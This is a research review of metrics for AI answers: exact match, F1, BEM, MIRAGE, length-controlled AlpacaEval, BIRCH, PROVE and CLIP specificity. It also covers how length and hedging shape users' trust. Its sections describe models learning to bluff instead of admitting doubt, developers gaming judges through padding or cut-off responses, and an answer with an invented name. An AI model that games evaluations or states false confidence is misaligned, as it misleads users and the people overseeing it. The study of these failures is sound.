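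BEM was trained on short phrases copied from a text, and it performs worse on longer answers. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* reports a correlation of 54 out of 100 between BEM and human verdicts, lower than for plain token recall. Bulian and colleagues warn that BEM generally accepts answers that add specific details, even when nothing supports them. If the correct answer is "powdery mildew", BEM could accept an answer that adds "no treatment is needed" as well as one that adds "spray with fungicide today". Checking which advice is right requires the photograph or an expert's full reply.

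### Forcing or extracting a short answer

For visual questions, testers can shorten the answer instead of changing the score. They can instruct the model to reply with one word or phrase, or let it write freely and have another model extract the short answer before matching it against the reference.

Roger, Humane and colleagues (2025), in *CHIRP*, tested the effect of the brevity instruction. They asked models of five sizes 100 questions from GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, with and without the instruction, and graded the answers by hand. For the larger models, overall accuracy was about the same either way, but the instruction often changed which questions they got right.

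To show this, the researchers calculated a "superscore", which counts a question as correct if either the short or the long answer was correct. It was higher than the accuracy of either format alone. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right in each format and has a superscore of 60. It then answered 40 correctly in both formats, 10 only in the short format and 10 only in the long one. Roger and colleagues conclude that the two formats test different skills. This is plausible, but the superscore alone doesn't prove it, because a second attempt in the same format can also produce some new correct answers.

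Forcing a short answer does not remove every matching error either. When asked who was wearing a helmet, one model answered "the player", and string matching marked this wrong because the reference was "the batter". In a check on LLaVA-1.5, string matching agreed with the researchers' grading only 75% of the time. Nine of the 100 GQA references were also wrong, which implies an error rate of roughly 3% to 15% in the full collection. A gap of a few points between two models could therefore come from errors in the references.

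The researchers' alternative, the CHIRP benchmark, uses no reference answers. It has 104 open-ended questions about AI-generated images, and people or vision-language models choose between two models' answers. These ratings favoured models with larger language components more clearly than scores on existing tests did. The criteria include completeness and the amount of detail, but not brevity, so CHIRP may favour padded answers.

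Extraction lets the model answer in its usual style. Awal and colleagues found that it sharply raised LLaVA's score and made Kosmos-2's score vary much less with the wording of the prompt.

Extraction leaves everything outside the extracted phrase unscored. "Possibly powdery mildew" and "This is definitely powdery mildew" both become "powdery mildew", as does the decisive answer, which loses its advice about treatment. With the hedged list, the extractor must either keep all four diseases or pick one, and picking the first would turn an evasive answer into a perfect one. A forced one-word reply contains no hedge or advice to score. Both workarounds can show whether a model names the right disease, but not whether its usual answer is brief, honest about doubt or useful.

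### Why guessing beats admitting doubt

A score can also reward the wrong kind of decisiveness. Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to the leaf having powdery mildew, and 20% each to downy mildew, rust and botrytis. The table shows the expected score for each of four possible replies.

| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powdery mildew | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Possibly powdery mildew | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
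| The list of all four diseases | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match and F1 favour the bare guess, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right, and recall favours the list. None of the three metrics gives the honest hedge an advantage.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing over admitting uncertainty. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong scoring. They argue that developers who optimise for such tests teach models to bluff, and that adding a few separate tests of honesty won't change this while the main ones still reward guessing.

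Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and penalise errors accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). The expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3). The 40% guess about mildew then has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should say that it doesn't know. With t = 0.25 the penalty is a third of a point, the expected score is 0.2, and guessing is worthwhile.

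Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest. The first declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70 under right-or-wrong scoring. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the first model still scores 60, while the second scores 70 − 90 = −20.

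A penalty for errors makes accurate grading more important. If exact match decides what counts as an error, a correct answer in a full sentence would lose 3 points instead of scoring zero. The rule also scores only answering and abstaining, although Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

Training on right-or-wrong scores can thus make a model sound like an expert without giving it an expert's judgment. The model learns to give a definite answer to every question, even when an expert would see that the evidence doesn't support one. The expert who examined the scarred tree bark, for example, left the cause open. If a test had asked only for the cause, that reply would have scored 0 on exact match, while a bare guess of "sapsucker" would have scored 1 if it matched the reference.

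## What can judge informativeness and brevity instead?

A language model with a written rubric can score brevity and completeness separately, which word overlap cannot do. But such judges tend to give higher scores to long, detailed answers, sometimes even when the details are false. Two other measures define information more directly. One tests how well a description picks out its image, and the other checks an answer's claims one by one. Neither penalises true but irrelevant statements.

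### How MIRAGE scores an answer

Dongre and colleagues took about 218,000 exchanges, each a single question and reply, that Ask Extension had collected between December 2012 and April 2025, and kept 29,650 after cleaning. The standard test has 8,184 of them, a second test has 3,934 in which the expert's answer depends on the place or season, and the other 17,532 are for training. In the standard test, 4,324 questions ask what a plant, pest or disease is, and 3,860 ask what to do about a problem.

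The identification questions are fairly easy to score because an answer is correct if it names the same thing as the expert, under any accepted scientific or common name. GPT-4.1 was correct 43.9% of the time, and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was correct 29.8% of the time.

For the management questions, Dongre and colleagues used three language models as judges: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning. Each tested model answers every question three times and each judge scores every answer, which gives nine sets of scores per question. The judges do not see the photograph. They give 0 to 4 points for each of four qualities:

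- Accuracy: the facts, diagnosis and advice agree with the expert's.
- Relevance: the answer stays on the question and avoids tangents.
- Completeness: the answer covers the expert's key points.
- Parsimony: the answer gives a concise, unambiguous conclusion and specific advice, without unnecessary detail.

An answer with a little surplus detail can still get 3 points for parsimony. One whose technical content obscures the advice gets 2, and one that offers only clutter and no usable advice gets 0. The overall score counts accuracy twice:

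(2 × accuracy + relevance + completeness + parsimony) / 20.

| Model | Accuracy | Relevance | Completeness | Parsimony | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.01 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 2.77 | 3.16 | 2.43 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.87 | 3.19 | 2.88 | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.77 | 3.14 | 2.87 | 2.43 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.40 | 2.89 | 2.05 | 2.84 | 0.63 |
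| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.09 | 2.38 | 1.78 | 2.08 | 0.52 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B have the same overall score but opposite faults. GPT-4o leaves out more of what the expert mentioned, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B adds more that nobody needed:

GPT-4o: (2 × 2.77 + 3.16 + 2.43 + 3.00) / 20 ≈ 0.71,

Qwen2.5-VL-32B: (2 × 2.87 + 3.19 + 2.88 + 2.43) / 20 ≈ 0.71.

Someone choosing between them would learn more from the separate scores.

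The formula lets a model offset each point lost on parsimony with one gained on completeness. In one test question, the owner of a potted pineapple had found worms in the soil and asked what they were and whether to treat the ground where the old soil had been thrown out. The expert wrote nearly 200 words, explaining that they were harmless millipedes that needed no treatment and adding advice on drainage, light, watering and pot size.

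Suppose a model replies, "These are millipedes. They are harmless and need no treatment." Those ten words answer both questions. A judge might give 4 points each for accuracy, relevance and parsimony, but only 2 for completeness because the advice on pots is missing. The overall score would be (8 + 4 + 2 + 4) / 20 = 0.9. A page-long reply that includes all the advice might get 4 for completeness and 2 for parsimony, and would also score 0.9. The completeness score counts everything in the expert's answer as necessary, even advice the owner didn't ask for.

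### Does the parsimony score measure brevity?

GPT-4.1 has the highest average parsimony score of the 22 models, although Dongre and colleagues use its long reply about tree bark as their example of verbosity. That reply may not be typical, and a score of 3.01 still allows for some surplus detail. But the judges also seem to have rewarded general quality when they scored parsimony, since parsimony and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.75 across the models. The rubric encourages this because its criteria include usable advice as well as brevity, and a wrong diagnosis seldom leads to usable advice.

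The parsimony score reflects something besides accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma 3 27B were at least as accurate as GPT-4o but scored 0.57 points lower on parsimony, while Claude 3 Haiku was much less accurate than all three and scored 2.84. Wordiness is the most likely explanation for these gaps. A word count beside each score would make it easier to tell how much of the score reflects length and how much usefulness.

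The judges agreed less about parsimony than about the other qualities. Dongre and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges rank the answers identically. For parsimony it ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, depending on the model that wrote the answers. These values sound higher than they are, because three judges who ranked at random would average a W of about 0.33. With three judges, the average rank correlation between pairs of judges is

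(3W − 1) / 2,

which gives 0.46 to 0.60. Each judge also put a different model first for parsimony: InternVL3-78B for DeepSeek, GPT-4o for Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 for Phi-4. The margins were 0.1 points or less, so the order at the top means little.

Judges can share a bias, so agreement among them would not prove that their scores are right. The study's reliability tests compare the judges with one another and with their own repeated runs, but not with people's ratings of the same answers, so it is unclear whether a gardener would notice the difference between an answer scored 2.4 for parsimony and one scored 3.0.

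The reference answers are a further weakness. Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter out replies in which experts were unsure or asked for more information. On 111 exchanges that they had labelled by hand, the filter caught 49 of the 51 unsatisfactory replies but also flagged 14 of the 60 sound ones, so it probably removed some good replies. Because the filter targets unsure replies, the reference answers will seldom support a model that honestly replies that it can't tell from the photograph.

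GPT-4.1 was also compared with reference answers it had helped to write. It had added the linked web material, and GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten the answers to identification questions. This could favour GPT-4.1's own style and choice of detail. Any such bias would affect the accuracy and completeness scores most, because both measure agreement with the reference.

A separate part of the benchmark includes cases in which the expert needed more information. In each of its 861 conversations, the model must decide at a given point whether to ask a question or answer. The experts asked in 56.6% of cases, so a model that always asked would be right that often. GPT-4o, the best model tested, was right 63.0% of the time, or 65.5% when it reasoned step by step first. A simple classifier trained on the words of such conversations reached 69.8%. It reached 89.3% when it also received a list of what was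 known and what was missing, so the hard part is noticing what is missing.

The project's website, MIRAGE, has a public leaderboard. The published results cover models up to early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Removing the effect of length from a judge's verdict

Length bias is a rater's tendency to score longer answers higher regardless of content. Developers can exploit it in an LLM judge by training or prompting their models to write more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the bias mathematically, without changing the judge.

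AlpacaEval is a text-only test with 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's response with a baseline response, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the model's is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary responses rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, the rate fell to 22.9%.

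Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation, the predicted probability that the model wins is

logistic(M + Q + φ × tanh(d / s)),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). M is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline, and Q adjusts for the particular instruction. The last term is the effect of length. In it, d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the hundredth.

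After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and calculate the win rate again. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its responses had been as long as the baseline's. Suppose M + Q is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the response is longer than the baseline by one standard deviation. The judge's predicted probability of preferring it is

logistic(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76) ≈ 55%.

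Without the length term it is logistic(−0.4) ≈ 40%, so the model had won through length alone.

The table shows win rates in percent for three models under each instruction about length.

| Model | Scoring | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Original | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
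| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

In the original scoring, Claude 2.1 could beat the standard version of GPT-4 by almost nine points just by writing more. Length control reduces that lead to 0.1 points, but concise responses still score lower than standard ones. Either the correction is incomplete or the concise responses lost something useful, and which is true is unclear from the win rates alone.

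The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between responses from two unnamed models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a small gain that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena voters may favour long responses themselves, and call the Arena a silver standard.

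A correction of this kind gives developers a new way to cheat. They could cut a response short whenever it was going badly, and the regression would attribute the loss to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore slightly penalise large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards.

Length control removes the reward for padding but does not reward brevity. The corrected score estimates how two responses would compare if they were equally long, so a model gets no credit for giving the same information in a third of the words. The regression also counts every word the same way, whether it belongs to the steps of a recipe or to a paragraph of filler.

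### Judges that see the image but favour detail

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that these judges hardly use the image, even though seeing it should let them reject details that are not in it. They tested the judges on pairs of answers from which people had already chosen the better one. On one collection of pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the people's choice 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it. Across six judges and two collections, the image never raised agreement by more than about four percentage points.

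The judges mostly chose the more detailed answer. Zou and colleagues call this "informativeness bias", using "informativeness" to mean how much detail an answer gives beyond a minimal reply. Informativeness in this sense differs from how far an answer narrows down what the asker needs to know, since a detailed answer can be entirely false.

To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was richer, without seeing the image. They then compared a judge's accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the richer answer with its accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the plainer one:

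bias = accuracy when the richer answer is better − accuracy when the plainer answer is better.

GPT-4o's bias as a judge was 85.3% − 26.3% = 59 points. Its 26.3% accuracy on the second group was far below the 50% expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias was smaller but still large, at 40.6 points. The plainer answer was better in only 32% of the pairs, which hid the bias. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

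Length explains only part of the bias. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. A length correction like AlpacaEval's would therefore leave most of the bias.

The researchers assume that people who chose the plainer answer did so because it was correct. Some may have chosen it because it was shorter or easier to follow. In those cases the judge gave too little weight to brevity rather than to correctness, which would still make it a poor judge of parsimony.

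Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first check both answers against the image, correct or remove whatever the image doesn't support, and merge the results into a single text. The judge then compares each original answer with that text to reach a verdict. In one example, the judge replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model cannot be confirmed. The corrected text keeps every true detail from both answers, so a detail should not be penalised merely because it is new.

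That last feature turned out to be important. A simpler method, in which the judge writes its own answer and uses it as the reference, made GPT-4o reject true details that its own answer had left out:

| GPT-4o as judge | Overall accuracy | Richer answer better | Plainer answer better | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
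| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

BIRCH improved all eight judges on both collections, by between 2.6 and 9.8 points. The gains were smallest for weaker models, which are worse at correcting the answers. In a timing test with one open-weight model, BIRCH increased the time per verdict from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. When the plainer answer was better, GPT-4o still chose the wrong one more than half the time, even with BIRCH.

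These results raise a doubt about the judges in MIRAGE, which never see the photograph. Zou and colleagues found that withholding the image made the bias worse, by up to 18.6 points. The expert's answer probably helps, since it gives the judge a reliable reference. But the judge cannot use it to check details the expert left out, and long answers contain many such details.

### How well a description picks out its image

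In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) define specificity without relying on a judge's taste. They consider a description more specific if it truthfully fits fewer images. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair" because it rules out large red chairs. This is similar to counting the possibilities an answer leaves open, with images in place of diagnoses or treatments.

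They took 5,000 photographs from COCO and compared four descriptions of each. One was an original human caption. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other three: a "verbose" paraphrase that added words but no information, a "composite" of the details in all five human captions, and a free description of the image. For example, one original caption describes three girls playing a video game together. The verbose version refers to "a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity", while the composite adds that they are young, sitting side by side and using a Nintendo Wii with wheels.

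Kapur and colleagues measured the specificity of each description with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They scored how well the description fits each of the 5,000 photographs, then ranked the photographs by score. A higher rank for the correct photograph means a more specific description. If it ranks fortieth, 39 other photographs fit the description better.

| Description | Average rank of the correct photograph |
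|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's free description | 7.9 |
| Composite | 12.2 |
| Original | 26.8 |
| Verbose | 34.2 |

The extra words in the verbose versions did not help pick out the photograph, and the rank got slightly worse. Kapur and colleagues suspect that CLIP had seen the original captions in training, which would give those captions a small advantage. That would not explain the gap between the composite and verbose versions, which remained after they adjusted for length.

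We can roughly convert these ranks into bits by treating the photographs ranked at or above the correct one as the remaining possibilities. The verbose descriptions then supply about log₂(5,000 / 34.2) ≈ 7.2 bits, and the composites about log₂(5,000 / 12.2) ≈ 8.7 bits.

People's preferences followed the same order. Thirty participants each saw a photograph with two descriptions and chose the one they preferred. The verbose and composite versions were matched for length in this test, and participants clearly favoured the composites. The verbose texts are rather clumsy, which could have put people off. Kapur and colleagues found that neither word frequency nor readability explained the choices.

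Kapur and colleagues also tested instructions about length. When the prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific, ranking about two places better. Descriptions written under a 200-character limit ranked about ten places worse than the concise ones, a gap they do not attribute to length. They suggest that a hard limit may cut a description off arbitrarily, while a request for concision lets the model select the most important details.

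False details did not generally improve a description's rank. When the researchers changed one detail in each of 37 accurate composites so that it no longer fitted the photograph, the average rank worsened from 17 to 31. The measure still cannot replace a check for errors, because it gives one score for the whole text and does not show which detail is wrong.

Specificity works better for comparing large sets of descriptions than for grading a single one. Once length was taken into account, whether a description was composite or verbose explained less than 2% of the variation in rank. CLIP also reads at most 77 tokens, too few for a long answer, and handles spatial relationships poorly.

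The larger limitation is that specificity does not depend on the question. A sentence about the blue fence behind a diseased rose would help pick out the photograph but would give the gardener no information about the disease. To score answers rather than descriptions, the metric would have to use other possible answers to the gardener's question as the alternatives, and someone would have to list them for each question.

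### Checking an answer claim by claim

Another approach is to break the answer into small claims and check each one. Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues do this in PROVE, a benchmark they presented in 2025 in *Trust but Verify*. They were responding to a fault in existing LLM judges. Suppose a model is asked how many puppies are in a photograph and answers, "There are four labradoodle puppies." A judge given only a short caption about four puppies on a rug can't verify the breed, and may mark a correct answer down for including it.

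PROVE starts from photographs with detailed captions written by people, averaging 136 words. A language model has converted each caption into about 41 simple facts about which things are present, what properties they have and how they relate to each other. GPT-4o then writes questions and answers, each with a short program that looks up the answer among these facts. Prabhu and colleagues discard any question whose program fails or returns a different answer, then filter out trivial, ambiguous and repeated ones, leaving about 10,600 questions. In a sample of 170, people judged 98.2% of the reference answers correct.

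To score a response, another language model extracts its facts in the same form. The two scores are versions of recall and precision, with facts in place of words:

helpfulness = share of the reference answer's facts that appear in the response,

truthfulness = share of the response's facts that the caption or the image supports.

Facts already stated in the question do not count towards helpfulness. The answer about the labradoodles gets full marks for helpfulness and truthfulness, since it gives the one fact the asker wanted and all three of its facts (puppies, four, labradoodles) are true. If it had also said that the puppies were on a red rug when the rug was blue, four of its five facts would be true, and its truthfulness would be 0.8.

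These scores agreed with human ratings of four models' responses much better than the LLM judges did:

| Scoring method | Correlation with people, helpfulness | Correlation with people, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Prometheus 2, a specialised judge | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| PROVE | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The judges in this comparison are small models, and a stronger one might have done better. Truthfulness is the weaker of PROVE's two scores. It is too high by 11% on average, mainly because the model that checks facts against the image accepts too many false claims. Without that check, the score's correlation with human judgments falls to 0.39, and it underestimates truthfulness by 15% because even a detailed caption leaves things out.

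PROVE can also score answers with wrong numbers too highly, because it matches facts by the similarity of their embeddings, which can be close for two different times on a watch. In one example, GPT-4o read a pocket watch showing 8:30 as 10:10. Exact match would have rejected that answer, but PROVE gave the response 73.7 out of 100 for helpfulness.

Of the 12 models tested, GPT-4o was the most helpful, scoring 57.9 for helpfulness and 85.7 for truthfulness. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the most truthful, scoring 50.5 for helpfulness and 87.3 for truthfulness. The correlation between the two scores across models was +0.1, which suggests that they are almost unrelated, although Prabhu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more helpful models make more false claims. The trade-off is easier to see between particular pairs of models. On questions that asked for a description, GPT-4o was 7.9 points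 more helpful than LLaVA-1.5-7B and 2.6 points less truthful.

Claim checking can distinguish two answers that token F1 scored the same. For the leaf with white patches, one answer listed four possible diseases, and the other named powdery mildew and advised against treatment. Both had an F1 of 0.33. If the extraction treats each listed disease as a claim, only one of the four is true, so the list scores 0.25 for truthfulness. The other answer scores 1 if its advice is right.

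However, truthfulness does not penalize padding with true statements. It is the proportion of claims that are true, so a response with one false claim out of two scores 0.5, and adding eight true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 0.9. Training a model on this score would therefore reward irrelevant detail. Also measuring the number of claims, or the share that are relevant to the question, would detect this padding.

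### Do judges mark down an honest hedge?

None of these studies directly tests whether a judge penalises a correct answer for admitting doubt, but there are signs that some would. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly gives no name, because none is visible in the photograph. The other gives an invented name and falsely states that it is inscribed on a bench. People preferred the first answer, but the judge chose the second. Yet when the model used as the judge had to answer the question itself, it replied that the image did not show the name. This is a single case, and the answers differ in more than their confidence.

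The parsimony rubric in MIRAGE also favors unhedged answers, since its criteria include an "unambiguous conclusion". A judge following it closely could deduct a point from the dogwood expert, who thought the tree probably had a canker disease but found it hard to tell from the photographs. The reward model that scored hedged replies about capital cities far below plain ones shows that an automatic rater can learn this preference. However, the answers in that test were easy to know, so a hedge added nothing useful.

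Claim checking has the opposite problem, because it treats hedged and confident answers alike. "Possibly powdery mildew" and "definitely powdery mildew" contain the same fact about the leaf, and there is no obvious way to represent the difference in confidence in PROVE's simple facts. If the disease is actually rust, both answers' scores would drop by the same amount, although the second would mislead the gardener more.

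A direct test would need pairs of answers with the same content and nearly the same length, one plain and one hedged, for questions of varying difficulty. A good judge should prefer the plain answer when the photograph shows enough to answer the question with confidence, and the hedged one otherwise. To tell which applies, the judge would need the image or an expert's estimate of how certain the answer can be. The reference answers in MIRAGE could not supply that estimate, because the filter removed the experts who were unsure.

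## Do long and cautious answers reduce users' trust?

People tend to trust an answer more when it is longer and less when it expresses doubt. The best-supported harm is misplaced trust, since people feel surer of longer answers without getting better at spotting the wrong ones. Hedges and refusals do reduce trust in a model or goodwill toward it somewhat, sometimes deservedly. There is little evidence that length alone does so, and researchers have mostly assumed that it wastes people's time without measuring whether it does.

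### Opposite claims, neither of them measured

Dongre and colleagues write that verbose and overly cautious answers hinder "user trust and satisfaction" and confound exact match and F1. They cite *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* at the end of that sentence. But in that paper, Adlakha and colleagues describe natural, informative and verbose responses as "a useful trait that helps build users' trust and engagement". The citation probably supports only the claim about exact match and F1, on which the two papers agree.

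Neither paper tested its claim about trust, because neither group of researchers asked people whether they trusted the answers.

The papers also cite conflicting evidence on whether people prefer short or long answers. Dongre and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fangyuan Xu and others to say that people, especially non-experts, tend to prefer short answers even when some details are missing. Adlakha and colleagues cite another 2023 study, led by Chiesurin, to say that users prefer verbose answers. Elsewhere, they say the same study shows that GPT-3's responses can appear trustworthy even when they depart from the passages they are supposed to draw on. On that description, the study is as much a warning about misplaced trust as evidence that verbosity is useful.

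### Trust, reliance, satisfaction and telling right from wrong

Part of the disagreement comes from using "trust" to mean several things. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbots' answers in real conversations, separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. A gardener may doubt a model's diagnosis but still spray the roses because there is nobody else to ask. Satisfaction is also separate, as is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

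Trust and reliance can be nearly unrelated in experiments. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers using a PDF, a selection of passages, or supporting text from a language model. The group given the language model's text was the worst at catching wrong answers. Yet the three groups trusted their supporting information about equally, and that trust barely correlated with reliance on the answers (0.06).

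*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. So even if long answers raise trust, that alone doesn't show whether they help or harm users.

### Longer explanations make people surer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length most directly, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed questions, with a language model's answers and explanations, to 301 people in the United States and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 (an older Google model) answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

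In the part of the study that varied length, 179 participants saw three kinds of explanation. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind had a median of 9 words and gave only the answer and a level of confidence, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. To test whether the extra confidence went to the right answers, Steyvers and colleagues used AUC, the probability that a participant gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word replies. A statistical test favoured no real difference between the two,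 so the long explanations didn't help people spot errors or clearly make them worse at it.

Confidence can rise while discrimination stays the same. Suppose a reader gives two right answers confidences of 70% and 60%, and two wrong ones 65% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. If longer explanations add 15 points to every estimate, the AUC remains 0.75, but average confidence rises from about 61% to 76% even though only half the answers are right.

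The long explanations in this study gave reasons, so the extra words were not pure filler. The researchers produced these explanations by leaving out any instruction about length, so they resemble what users normally see. But the participants knew too little to use the reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. A plant pathologist reading a long diagnosis might well notice the faulty step that these participants missed.

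Other experiments found a similar effect for explanations in general. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people rely more on a model's responses when it gives explanations, but rely less on wrong responses when it gives sources or when the explanation contains inconsistencies.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with persuasive chatbots, found a seemingly conflicting result: answer length did not predict how much participants' confidence changed. But its conditions differed in average length by only 21 words, whereas the long and short explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study differed by at least 40. The condition with longer answers also had different content, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of length.

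### What kind of detail wins trust

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, studied what people trust in short answers that a system compiles from retrieved documents. They paired a response built on relevant sources with a weaker one, which either covered a single aspect of the topic or relied only on what the model had learned in training. In 300 comparisons, twenty-one crowd workers chose the response they trusted more.

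Participants chose the better response in only 84 of the 300 cases. Some of the other cases were ties, but many participants preferred the weaker response because it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. One liked that it named practical resources. Specific examples often raised trust whether or not they were accurate. When the researchers added truthful notes about each response's sources or gaps, participants chose the better response in 165 cases.

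Detail could also put people off. One participant found a response's broader view unhelpful for a question about meat dishes. This suggests that tangents may lose the trust that relevant detail gains, though the evidence is scattered comments. The numbers are also less certain because six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The weaker responses were poorly sourced or narrow but not necessarily false, so trusting one was not always a mistake.

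### Hedges lower reliance, as they should

In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the wording "I am not sure" strongly lowered participants' confidence for all three models and both types of question. The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. To simulate a model that expresses its uncertainty more accurately, they then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

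Users' own choices on the exam questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't give them a better one. A good hedge is most useful to someone who can check the answer elsewhere, such as a gardener who can write to an extension service.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar loss of confidence with medical questions. In its experiment with 404 people, some participants could consult a fictional AI search engine. First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but…", reduced their confidence in the system and made them less inclined to agree with it.

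Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening of an AI assistant's reply, such as "I think it's…", without the answer. Participants could rely on the assistant or say they would look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after a confident opening and about as often after a plain one, but after a hedge they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They probably reacted more strongly to the wording than ordinary users would, because they had nothing else to judge by and there was no real downside to looking things up.

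Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, relying on it earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so it pays to rely whenever p is above one half.

For one group, confident wording always came with right answers and hedged wording with wrong ones. These participants learned the pattern within about 20 rounds and made the right choice 97% of the time overall. The other two groups saw five misleading replies among the first 20, and after that the wording became reliable.

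| Misleading replies | Right choices in the misleading rounds | Right choices in the reliable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident but wrong | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged but right | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedging did more damage than false confidence at first, but after the same number of reliable rounds, people had recovered completely from the hedging and not from the false confidence. False confidence also made people misread the hedges. They relied on 9% of hedged answers, all of them wrong, compared with 3% in the original test.

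Zhou and colleagues call participants who were shown falsely confident answers over-reliant because early on they accepted 81% of confident answers, when only 66% were right. But under the game's rules, accepting a confident answer gained an average of 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32 points, so someone who couldn't tell which ones were wrong should have accepted them all. The lasting drop in performance is better evidence of harm, though its exact size is uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

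### When a wrong answer pleases more than a refusal

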